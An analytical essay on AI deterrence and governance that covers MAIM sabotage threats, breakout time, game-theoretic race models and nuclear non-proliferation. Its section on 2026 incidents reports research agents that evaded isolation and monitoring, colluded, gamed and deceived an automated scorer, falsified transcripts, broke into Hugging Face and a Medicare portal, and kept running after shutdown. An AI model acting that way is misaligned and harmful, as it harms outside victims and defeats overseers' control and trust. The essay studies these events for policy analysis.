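*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. One of them, by Seth Baum and colleagues, proposes an idea closer to Waltz's. It suggests that rival AI powers could coexist if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. This scheme conflicts with MAIM because it would protect data centres from the attacks that MAIM needs to be possible. A state in the lead would much prefer Baum's scheme to MAIM.

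Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since sabotage is not retaliation and stops a training run whoever carries it out. This is true, and it removes the condition that is hardest to meet in biological deterrence. But a government that puts its failed training run down to bad luck has no reason to be afraid and will try again. If it does suspect sabotage, it may blame the wrong country. A third party could try to start a catalytic war between the United States and China by damaging an American data centre and planting evidence that China did it.

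#### Is losing the project enough of a penalty?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, doubt that the threat would deter a determined state. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a state faces essentially the same outcome, "loss of the program", whether it obeys the threat or suffers the attack, so it may as well try to build superintelligence.

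Threatening only to sabotage a project is deterrence by denial, which works poorly when the prize is enormous. Suppose a project costs 10, dominance is worth 1,000 to the state that achieves it, and sabotage succeeds 90% of the time. A state that tries can expect to gain 10% × 1,000 = 100, ten times what it spends. Sabotage alone would have to succeed more than 99% of the time to make the attempt a bad investment.

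To deter such a state with sabotage that succeeds 90% of the time, its rivals would have to add a punishment. If the punishment fell only on failed attempts, it would have to do damage of more than 100. Damage on that scale would require attacks at the top of the escalation ladder, where the targets have nothing to do with AI and the risk of war is greatest.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state that could not be talked out of racing. Small attacks would show that its rivals were serious and force it to spend money on protection instead of research. If it ignored every warning and fortified its sites, its rivals would know what it intended. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would keep racing under these conditions. Their answer makes a good case that sabotage would slow a race, but a weaker case that the threat of sabotage would prevent one. A state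 that has spent years hardening its data centres against small attacks will also be harder to stop when stopping it becomes urgent.

### Noticing a bid in time

Rivals can sabotage only what they can see. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), thinks that the United States and China would often misjudge how close the other was. (Hendrycks edits the magazine that published this criticism.)

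Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to count, but a new method can matter as much as any of them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model, R1, that had needed far less money and equipment than its American competitors. Senior American officials said it surprised them. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies to report, and many laboratories work at several sites, so there is a lot to watch. Spying also causes trouble, because an agent who can find out how far a rival has got can usually steal the work too.

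Both false alarms and missed threats could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, China stockpiles advanced chips for a nationwide cloud computing service, and the United States mistakes this for a dash to superintelligence and attacks. In another, American spies miss a new kind of model. Each government also knows that the other fears being attacked first, which gives both a reason to hurry.

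Governments have an incentive to attack on thin evidence. Suppose a rival's dominance would do a government 1,000 units of harm, and a strike would certainly prevent it but bring 20 units of harm through retaliation and lost goodwill. The strike is then worthwhile whenever the government puts the chance of an imminent breakthrough above 2%. At that threshold, 98 out of 100 strikes would hit a harmless project. If quiet sabotage brought only 2 units of harm, the threshold would fall to 0.2%. Replacing missiles with hacking, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, would therefore make mistakes less destructive but more common.

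Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had thought of MAIM, and that openness and inspection would reduce them. They are right that frightened governments would spy and consider sabotage anyway. Complete secrecy is also hard to keep. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and concluded that AI secrets would leak in a similar way. The objection still applies to the version of MAIM that Hendrycks and Khoja say exists by default, in which each side relies on its own spies, without inspections.

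#### Breakout time

A country's breakout time is how long it needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) argues that threats of sabotage can keep the peace only if rivals can detect and stop the attempt in less time than that. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to advanced AI development.

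Automated research could greatly shorten the breakout time. Suppose the last stage of the work would take human researchers two years, and rivals would need three months to notice it and another two weeks to decide and act.

| Speed-up from automated research | Breakout time | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | More than 20 months |
| 5 times | 4.8 months | About 1 month |
| 10 times | 2.4 months | None (about 1 month too late) |
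| 50 times | About 2 weeks | None (about 3 months too late) |

David Abecassis, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years. The duration depends as much on how much work is left at the start as on the speed-up, and nobody knows either number. If ten years of human research remained, a tenfold speed-up would still leave a year. Hendrycks and Khoja's fallback is to draw the line earlier, before research is fully automated, to leave a wider margin. This is sensible, but earlier stages look more like ordinary research, and checking them would take inspectors with a right of entry.

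Barnett and Scher suggest that countries could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres, as navies scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. Countries might also have to delete AI systems that could automate research, though it would be hard to verify that nobody had kept a copy.

For the threat of sabotage to work, a laboratory's security must be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing its models but weak enough to let foreign governments spy on its work and sabotage it. Barnett and Scher also ask whether sabotage can be repeated, since each attack shows the victim a weakness to repair. The company that owns the laboratory has commercial reasons to repair every weakness, whatever its government has promised.

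Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a project rich enough to aim for superintelligence could use its own AI systems to find and fix security flaws, and might become very hard to hack. Its rivals could then threaten it only with missiles. They also note that even in recent wars between countries with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have done severe, well-targeted damage. They do not reject deterrence, because a race also risks nuclear war and they cannot say whether racing or deterrence carries the greater risk.

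Their other point is that MAIM can delay progress beyond today's best systems but does not obviously stop it. Chips and methods keep improving, and developers are learning to train models on computers in many places at once, so sooner or later a developer will not need a giant data centre to make that progress. Hendrycks and colleagues would partly agree, as they want the stand-off to last only until the powers can agree on a slow, jointly supervised recursion. The delay is useful if governments use it to reach that agreement and researchers use it to work on safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say it could be harmful if states use it to train AI systems to overpower each other, because systems trained for that may be the most likely to seek power for themselves.

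### Where to draw the line, and what happens when someone crosses it

A threat to respond to the use of a nuclear weapon has an obvious trigger, but several critics have objected that MAIM does not. Barnett and Scher want a line that outsiders can monitor, that each side has explained to the other, and that marks something the sides really want to prevent. They suggest the line could be training a model with a certain level of hacking skill.

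Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM already has a line, the intelligence recursion. They think disruption is clearly justified if a huge fleet of AI systems is designing the next generation without human involvement. They also argue that lines need not be exact. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying how destructive, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Laws that require people to act "reasonably" are also vague but still influence behaviour.

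The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks, because an attacker who blacks out a country knows that he has attacked it, however vague the threat was. A laboratory that automates its research gradually may never take a step that its staff recognize as crossing a line. If AI systems do 95% of the work and a person approves each new design in a few minutes, the company and a rival can disagree about whether people are in charge. The law also has judges to decide what "reasonable" means, while each state under MAIM would decide for itself where the line is.

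Hendrycks and Khoja say that, in the worst case, a state would learn from the first small attacks that it had gone too far. To learn this, it would have to notice the attacks, recognise them as a warning and know which of its activities had caused them. India and Pakistan still alarmed each other by accident, even though they had decades of practice and lists of each other's nuclear sites.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that MAIM works only on governments that already accept its premises. A leader who thinks superintelligence is marketing hype will not see a large training run as a provocation, and will see an attack on the data centre as plain aggression. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to catch up with the facts, as it did with nuclear weapons. Intelligence agencies already routinely prepare attacks on rivals' computers, so the means would be ready. But presidents and generals on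 both sides might not understand those attacks in the same way, and it would be dangerous to discover this during one.

### The suicide region

Threats of sabotage would be unnecessary if fear of an AI disaster kept every government from racing. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a mathematical model to argue that this fear may have no effect once a race is under way.

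David Tan, an economist, begins with a nuclear first strike. Let p be the chance that the strike destroys all the enemy's weapons, V the gain if it does, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of making the attempt. A government that holds its fire stays at peace and gets 0. It is indifferent between striking and waiting when

p × V − (1 − p) × D − I = 0

which means that the gain has to reach

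V = (I + (1 − p) × D) ÷ p

As D rises, so does the gain needed to justify a strike, as in ordinary nuclear deterrence.

Now suppose that two states are racing to deploy a very powerful AI system. The first to deploy has a chance p of a system that works as intended, and takes the whole prize V. Otherwise the system escapes control and does damage D to both states. The state that deploys first expects p × V − (1 − p) × D − I, as before. But the state that waits no longer gets 0. Its rival deploys instead, with the same chance of disaster, so it expects −(1 − p) × D. The risk of disaster appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, leaving

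V = I ÷ p

With p at 80% and I at 10, the two cases look like this:

| Damage from disaster | Gain needed for a nuclear first strike | Gain needed to deploy AI first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 262.5 | 12.5 |

If the prize is worth 30 and a disaster would do damage of 100, deploying first brings an expected loss of 6 (24 − 20 − 10 = −6), and waiting brings an expected loss of 20. A rational government therefore deploys, although it expects to be worse off than if nobody had built the system. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the suicide region. In this example it runs from 12.5 to 37.5, and if the damage rises to 1,000, it runs from 12.5 to 262.5. A worse disaster enlarges the region because it lowers the expected payoff of deploying without making anyone less willing to deploy.

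Two features of the race produce this result. Tan assumes that a working system would let the winner dominate the loser completely, so the winner would not have to fear a second strike. Waiting does not protect a state, because a rival's mistake would harm it as much as the rival.

#### How much depends on the rival

The second feature is more doubtful. The calculation assumes that the rival will deploy if the first state does not. If both held back, both would get 0, which is better than either outcome above. Tan acknowledges a model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon in which mutual restraint is stable when the danger of misaligned AI outweighs the advantage of being first. He says the results differ because their model concerns states that can still choose whether to race, while his concerns states that are already racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object to treating any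 rival as certain to race, because a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race.

Even in a race, the cancellation is exact only if one state's restraint doesn't change the risk of disaster. Suppose that when one state holds back, the other hurries less, does more safety research and cuts the risk from 20% to 10%. The gain needed to justify deploying first then rises from 12.5 to 25 if the damage is 100, and from 12.5 to 137.5 if the damage is 1,000. Fear of disaster restrains governments again, though less than it restrains a nuclear attacker.

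The opposite belief, that one's own system is safer than the rival's, strengthens the incentive to race. Suppose a government thinks that its own system has an 80% chance of working as intended and its rival's only 70%, and that a failure would do damage of 100. It will then deploy first even if the prize is worth nothing, to keep the rival from doing so. Greater fear of a disaster makes it race harder. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of several AI companies, each of whom says that safety requires his own company to stay ahead.

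#### Adding sabotage to the race

States in this model can only deploy or wait, and sabotage gives them a third option. If each state can wreck the other's project 90% of the time, and we ignore the drawbacks of sabotage, a state that tries to deploy first succeeds one time in ten. The prize needed to justify trying therefore rises tenfold, from 12.5 to 125. Waiting also becomes safer, since a state can usually stop its rival. With a prize of 30, the expected loss is 2 from waiting and 9.6 from trying to deploy.

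This is the best case for MAIM, because the threat of sabotage discourages racing, which fear of disaster did not do. But D still cancels out. Sabotage works by making the prize harder to win, and world domination may be worth far more than 125.

Tan also warns that monitoring can make a race more dangerous. Both sides can be careful while inspections show that a rival is years away, but once inspections show that it is weeks away, the state that is behind may deploy an unsafe system of its own in desperation. MAIM would let that state attack the rival's project instead, which is probably less dangerous for everyone else, but the state would still be under pressure to act when its rival is weeks away.

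Tan's own remedies change the payoffs. One is for the winner to share the prize. With the figures above, the loser would have to receive 40% of it if a disaster would do damage of 100, and about 49% if it would do 1,000. The other is for a developer to hand over a large deposit in advance, which it loses if it deploys a system that has not passed an independent safety check. The right deposit would be twice the damage a disaster would do to each state, which Tan admits nobody could pay in the worst cases. Both remedies need someone with power over the winner. A state that has just gained control of the world can keep the loser's share, so an agreement to share would have to be enforceable before the race ended.

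### Beyond two or three great powers

Hendrycks and colleagues write mainly about superpowers, but one feature of their scheme, that any single rival can stop a project, should also work with a larger number of states. Unlike the allies who left Japan's gas attacks on China unanswered, a state that sabotages a rival's bid for dominance is protecting itself, and it may never be caught.

Having more rivals also makes a mistaken attack more likely. Suppose that each rival has a 30% chance of detecting and stopping a real bid for superintelligence and a 2% chance each year of attacking a harmless project by mistake, and that they judge independently.

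| Rivals able to sabotage the project | Chance that a real bid is stopped | Chance of a mistaken attack in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% |
| 2 | 51% | 4% |
| 10 | 97% | 18% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 64% |

Fifty rivals threatening sabotage would stop almost anyone from achieving dominance, but also from running a large data centre for long. The most suspicious government would in effect decide how much AI everyone else could have.

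Few communities could carry out this kind of sabotage. Breaking into a well-defended laboratory takes a capable intelligence service, and hitting a data centre on another continent takes long-range missiles. A town-sized realm in Yarvin's Patchwork would have neither. Some larger states might be in a worse position, because they have weapons but little else. Hendrycks and Khoja mention that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' work.

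The great powers would deter one another, while everyone else, including small communities, would mostly live under a restriction that the great powers had designed. Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM, like nuclear deterrence, requires dangerous capabilities to stay with rational actors. The second part of their strategy is therefore to keep advanced chips and models away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. Governments would license each sale of advanced chips, record where the chips went and send officers to check. The chips could report their own location and shut down if someone moved them across the wrong border. This part of the strategy also covers AI agents that somebody has let loose, since threatening a rival government would not stop them.

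Those outside the club may not accept this. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. Hatz cites a study by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, who conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in the American lead. In their view, the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and had a shared interest in keeping others out. A small community has no interest in being kept out, unless it fears what its neighbours would build more than it fears exclusion.

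More competitors also make Tan's pessimistic assumption more realistic, because there is less hope that all the others will hold back. The same is true of the groups that might one day make mirror bacteria. Tan states that the shared risk still cancels out with any number of players, but leaves the full analysis for later.

As the necessary equipment becomes cheaper, there will be more projects to watch, in smaller buildings, and fewer will justify a missile strike. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that inspections by AI systems could help then. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the simplest forms of MAIM need no treaty, but that the more stable ones include verification and enforcement. Barnett and Scher, who started out wanting an international "off switch", reach the same conclusion. If countries monitored each other closely, gave up some of their data centres and kept the ability to shut down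 dangerous work anywhere, they would have something very like that switch.

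## AI agents that attack without orders

A government that threatens to sabotage a rival's data centre expects someone on the other side to weigh the threat. AI agents are systems that carry out long series of actions on a computer without asking a person to approve each one. In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of several organisations although nobody had told them to. It is not clear that threatening the company that ran the agents, or the agents themselves, would have prevented the break-ins.

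### Tracing the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the tests in a closed environment and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. According to a technical report OpenAI published that August, agents reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. OpenAI says that it did not intend these actions and that they resulted from the agents' attempts to solve the tests.

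Researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, independently examined the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. They set out to trick the automated scorer of their work, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their recorded reasoning shows that they knew the attack was out of bounds.

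Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their text, though they say it removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions. They did not examine how OpenAI had handled the incident.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. On 19 July an unrelated alarm led OpenAI's staff to investigate, and they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already cancelled two of them while dealing with the break-in (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

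Attribution therefore took a week from the end of the attack, compared with almost seven years for the anthrax letters. But OpenAI, the agents' owner, made the connection and chose to tell the victim. Hugging Face had clues, including the name of an OpenAI server, and might have identified the source alone. It might also have blamed the wrong party, because the agents had worked through accounts and computers belonging to organisations with no part in the tests. OpenAI says the agents behaved like skilled human attackers. A victim that retaliated against the first plausible suspect before 20 July could easily have chosen the wrong one.

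### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and took public and non-public data. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not know about the breach until OpenAI reported it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after the Hugging Face attack led it to review earlier tests. It did not email Services Australia until 10 September, and it used an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency noticed the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

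| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| First to notice | Hugging Face, by 16 July | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Time from start of break-in to notice | 9 days | 83 days |

OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had seen personal records. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company had not sent its email. The chance of identification in the inequality was therefore close to zero until OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the breach.

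In early September, outside researchers reported about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki, and OpenAI then acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this publicly, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). By October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

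### Inquiries instead of retaliation

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists the investigations that followed by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (which polices unfair business practices) and several state attorneys general. Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

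On 16 November California sued OpenAI, asking a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, as Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. The state also wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests, but had made only 27 of them public. Not all of these were successful attacks, and no court has tested the claims. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 for each of the two defendants. OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day searching its records for such incidents, so a court order to change its methods would probably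 matter much more than the fine.

None of these responses was the kind of retaliation that mutual deterrence relies on. OpenAI halted its own model to contain a fault. Hugging Face helped to trace the attack and did not strike back. The inquiries are meant to establish facts before anyone decides on a penalty. California's lawsuit could end in punishment, but a court that OpenAI has to obey will decide the case, and Yarvin's Patchwork has no such court.

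The Australian case comes closer to Patchwork, because Australia and the United States have no common authority above them. A foreign company's agent entered Australian government computers, and the government responded with questions, a hearing and plans for new rules. But the harm was small, the company had confessed, and Australia wants American AI companies to invest there. None of these conditions would hold if an agent from a hostile country shut down a hospital network and the company running the agent said nothing.

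### Threatening the developer

Nguyen and colleagues reject the idea of a rogue agent. In their view, an agent's actions result from human decisions about goals and safeguards, and starting an inquiry with the agent's behaviour helps the company defend itself. They see no evidence that OpenAI could not have controlled the agents.

OpenAI had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. On 26 May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July another alarm revealed that agents had taken over an internal system. OpenAI took the system offline, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The attack began four days later. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *California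 sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI concedes that with hindsight some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. But in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, its spokesperson says the lawsuit singles the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

Nguyen and colleagues are right that OpenAI made choices that a threat could have influenced. But they go too far in treating the agents' conduct as simply the product of those choices, since nobody at the company planned for 700 agents to attack another firm. A company can still be at fault for failing to contain a system whose actions it didn't foresee.

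Pressure has already made OpenAI somewhat more careful. After the outcry in Australia, it told the government of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon said the company now monitored training in real time, with an alarm for agents that used the internet in ways they should not. California's complaint describes how such measures worked on 20 September, when another agent allegedly escaped during a training run. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for two hours before people intervened.

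Punishment has less effect on failures that nobody expects. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the company's tentative explanation that the behaviour may have come from training meant to make models resist prompt injections (hidden instructions that outsiders plant to hijack them). If so, a safety measure created a new danger, much as the bomber circling over Thule could have caused the false alarm it was there to prevent. Fear of punishment would have made a developer more likely to add this training.

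Suppose, for illustration, that a developer's agents cause 100 incidents a year, 80 of them after warnings that staff could have acted on. If fear of punishment makes staff act on nine out of ten of those warnings, this prevents 72 incidents and leaves 28. If the company later runs four times as many agents and incidents grow in proportion, the total rises to 112 a year.

A threat also has to reach the people who see the warnings. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or grasp its significance. Sagan found the same gap between leaders and subordinates in nuclear forces. Nguyen and colleagues add that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes.

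A victim may not even know which organisation to threaten. OpenAI has described separate incidents in which its models reached the public internet while outside organisations, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, were testing them. A victim could blame the company that built the model, the organisation that ran the test, or both.

#### An excuse for real attackers

Once everyone knows that agents can attack by accident, a community that attacks on purpose can claim that its agents acted alone. Suppose its victims know who attacked and have a 90% chance of retaliating if they consider the attack deliberate. If they accept the excuse 19 times out of 20, the chance of retaliation falls to 4.5%. If retaliation would do 100 units of damage, the attacker expects to lose 4.5 units, which is too little to deter an attack worth 10 units to it.

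Victims could remove the excuse that agents acted without orders by punishing accidents as harshly as attacks, but wars would then start over accidents. At Anzio a German commander accepted that a cloud of gas was accidental, and in 2022 Pakistan did not retaliate for a stray Indian missile. Those accidents were easier to believe in than an unordered attack by agents would be, because a single shell or missile doesn't look like a campaign. The Hugging Face attack, by contrast, lasted for days and showed coordination and planning.

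Proof that an attack was accidental would have to come from the developer's own records, which the agents may have altered. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers examined. The falsifications were all small in scale and, as far as the recorded reasoning showed, meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people. According to METR, a full independent investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months (*After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, The Decoder). A victim whose forces could not survive a second attack might not wait that long before retaliating.

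### Threatening the AI system

Communities could also threaten the agents themselves. This would work only if an AI system wants something that others can take away, and believes they will take it away if it attacks and not otherwise.

The July agents show how badly a threat can fail when obeying gains the target nothing. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them if they had cheated. They still cheated and put great effort into hiding it, which in terms of the inequality was an attempt to lower the chance of identification. An honest agent with an impossible task would have failed anyway, so it had no reason to obey the rules.

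Agents with nothing left to lose were also useful to the others. Some agents sought out those that had little of their allotted effort left and persuaded them to run experiments likely to ruin their own tasks. One argued that the other agent would lose no score by helping, because it had already seen an answer it should not have seen.

#### Giving AI systems something to lose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose deliberately giving AI systems a stake in peace. They consider future systems that match human abilities, make long-term plans and have goals that people do not share. They argue that, by default, humans and such systems would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

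The payoffs below are invented to show the argument. Both sides have the same ones.

| Choice | Payoff if the other side holds back | Payoff if the other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 5 | 1 |
| Hold back, no trade | 3 | 0 |
| Hold back, with trade | 7 | 0 |

Without trade, attacking is better in both columns (5 instead of 3, and 1 instead of 0), so both sides attack and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. They would do this even if neither side hated the other.

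Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems rights that change the payoffs. *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that a right against needless harm, like the one the law gives some animals, would spare an AI from cruelty but give it little reason to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein favour the economic rights companies already have to own property, make contracts and sue. An AI with these rights could earn and keep things by working with people, and would lose future earnings by attacking them. People would also lose the value of the AI's work if they destroyed it.

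In the example, suppose trade adds 4 to each side's payoff from peace. If the other side holds back, holding back then brings 7, more than the 5 from attacking. But attacking is still better if the other side attacks. Holding back is therefore the better choice only for a side that puts the chance of being attacked below two thirds, so with rights in place some trust is still needed, but a moderate amount is enough.

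*Beyond Control*, a LessWrong post that restates the argument, considers the alternative of relying on guardrails and imposed duties dangerously unstable. The 2026 incidents partly support that worry, since agents got past several of OpenAI's controls, but they don't support the remedy. The argument requires an AI that cares about its future over a span of years. The July agents were trying to pass a test, and property would not have mattered to a system that stops when its test ends.

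The arrangement also depends on people remaining useful to the AI. If an AI could eventually do everything itself, trade with humans might add only 1 to its payoff. Peace would then be worth 4, less than the 5 from attacking, and the dilemma would return just when the AI was most dangerous. By then the AI might have used its property to pay for computers and human helpers, which would make an attack more likely to succeed.

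Each side has to believe that the other will keep its promise. Legislatures can repeal rights, and an AI that expected people to confiscate its savings once they felt safer would have a reason to attack first. People, in turn, would have difficulty telling an AI that had accepted the bargain from one that was waiting for a better moment to attack. If an AI could own property and be legally liable for its own debts, a developer might also leave it with very little money to pay for the damage, which would strengthen Nguyen and colleagues' complaint about companies hiding behind their agents.

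### Systems that copy themselves

In July the models ran on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could stop them by shutting down its own workloads, but this took time. OpenAI reported that everything involving that family of models had shut down by 23 July, then found another version still running on 29 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different model also found material left behind by earlier agents that were no longer running, and used it to take control of an internal system again.

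One can only guess how threats would work against an AI that copied itself onto other people's computers. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that in September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The July attack is only indirect evidence for this forecast, because breaking into a company takes different skills from surviving unnoticed on hijacked machines.

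A victim of such a system might trace an attack to one hijacked computer and find that its owner knew nothing about it. The developer might have lost control of the system months before, or a thief might have stolen it and set it loose. Copies could change as they spread, making it hard to show that two of them came from the same source. People would also suspect AI attacks when ordinary faults occurred. When Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic systems had failures in November 2026, the US homeland security secretary said an unnamed contact thought superintelligence could be responsible, although the secretary was 98% certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. The explanations that emerged were a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

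Punishment would be harder still. Suppose there are 1,000 copies of an AI and investigators have a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all of them is about 0.004%. If investigators delete 900 and the remaining 100 double in number every day, there will be 1,000 again in a little over three days. Threatening deletion would do little to deter an AI that cared only whether some copy of itself survived.

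A copy that cared about its own survival might be easier to deter, but nobody knows whether it would care. The agents that sacrificed their own tasks for the group in July make it at least conceivable that it would not. Salib and Goldstein's stake might still help deter such a system, because a court can freeze a bank account without finding every copy of its owner. The court would then have to decide whether all the copies owned the money together, and whether to punish 999 of them for what one had done. Collective punishment would give the copies a reason to restrain one another. But a peaceful copy that expected to lose everything because of another's attack would have less reason to stay peaceful.

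## What restriction achieves and costs

Mutual threats look unreliable against plagues and runaway software, but a global restriction might not do better. The longest trial of restriction is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. It has rules and inspectors but no world army to enforce it, which makes it much weaker than Alexander's UniGov. Governments have, however, used force several times to keep others from getting nuclear weapons.

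### The bargain and the inspectors

The treaty allows the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China to keep their nuclear weapons because they had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Every other member promises never to make or acquire any. In return, these members have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy under Article IV, and Article VI commits all members, including the five, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

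The treaty took effect in 1970 and almost every country has joined. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) names Israel, India and Pakistan as notable exceptions, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and tested a bomb in 2006. As Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?* explains, Article X lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have threatened its supreme interests.

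The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members keep their promise. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), it collects each country's accounts of its nuclear material, reviews the design of its facilities and visits them to verify what the country has declared. Inspectors can usually tell when uranium is missing from a declared site, but they struggle to find sites that nobody declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected facilities until inspectors uncovered it after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, but members can decline to sign it.

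The IAEA cannot punish anyone. Its board can report a country to the UN Security Council, where each of the five recognised nuclear states has a veto. A government thinking of cheating therefore has to estimate the chance that others will respond, just as it would under mutual deterrence. That chance is low if the government has an ally with a veto.

### Nine nuclear states instead of twenty-five

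In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters that 15, 20 or 25 might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them now. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991.

Alliances explain much of the difference. West Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all had the industry to build a bomb eventually, and all had American protection. When South Korea and Taiwan began secret work in the 1970s, Washington pressed them to stop, and they depended on it too heavily to refuse. But alliances don't explain why Sweden, which was neutral, gave up the idea in the 1960s after studying a bomb for years.

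Cost explains less about which countries have built nuclear weapons. Libya spent decades trying to buy a bomb and failed. The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that governments that bully their scientists tend to ruin their own programmes. Yet North Korea, one of the poorest countries in the world, succeeded, while Germany and Japan could easily have paid for a bomb but never built one.

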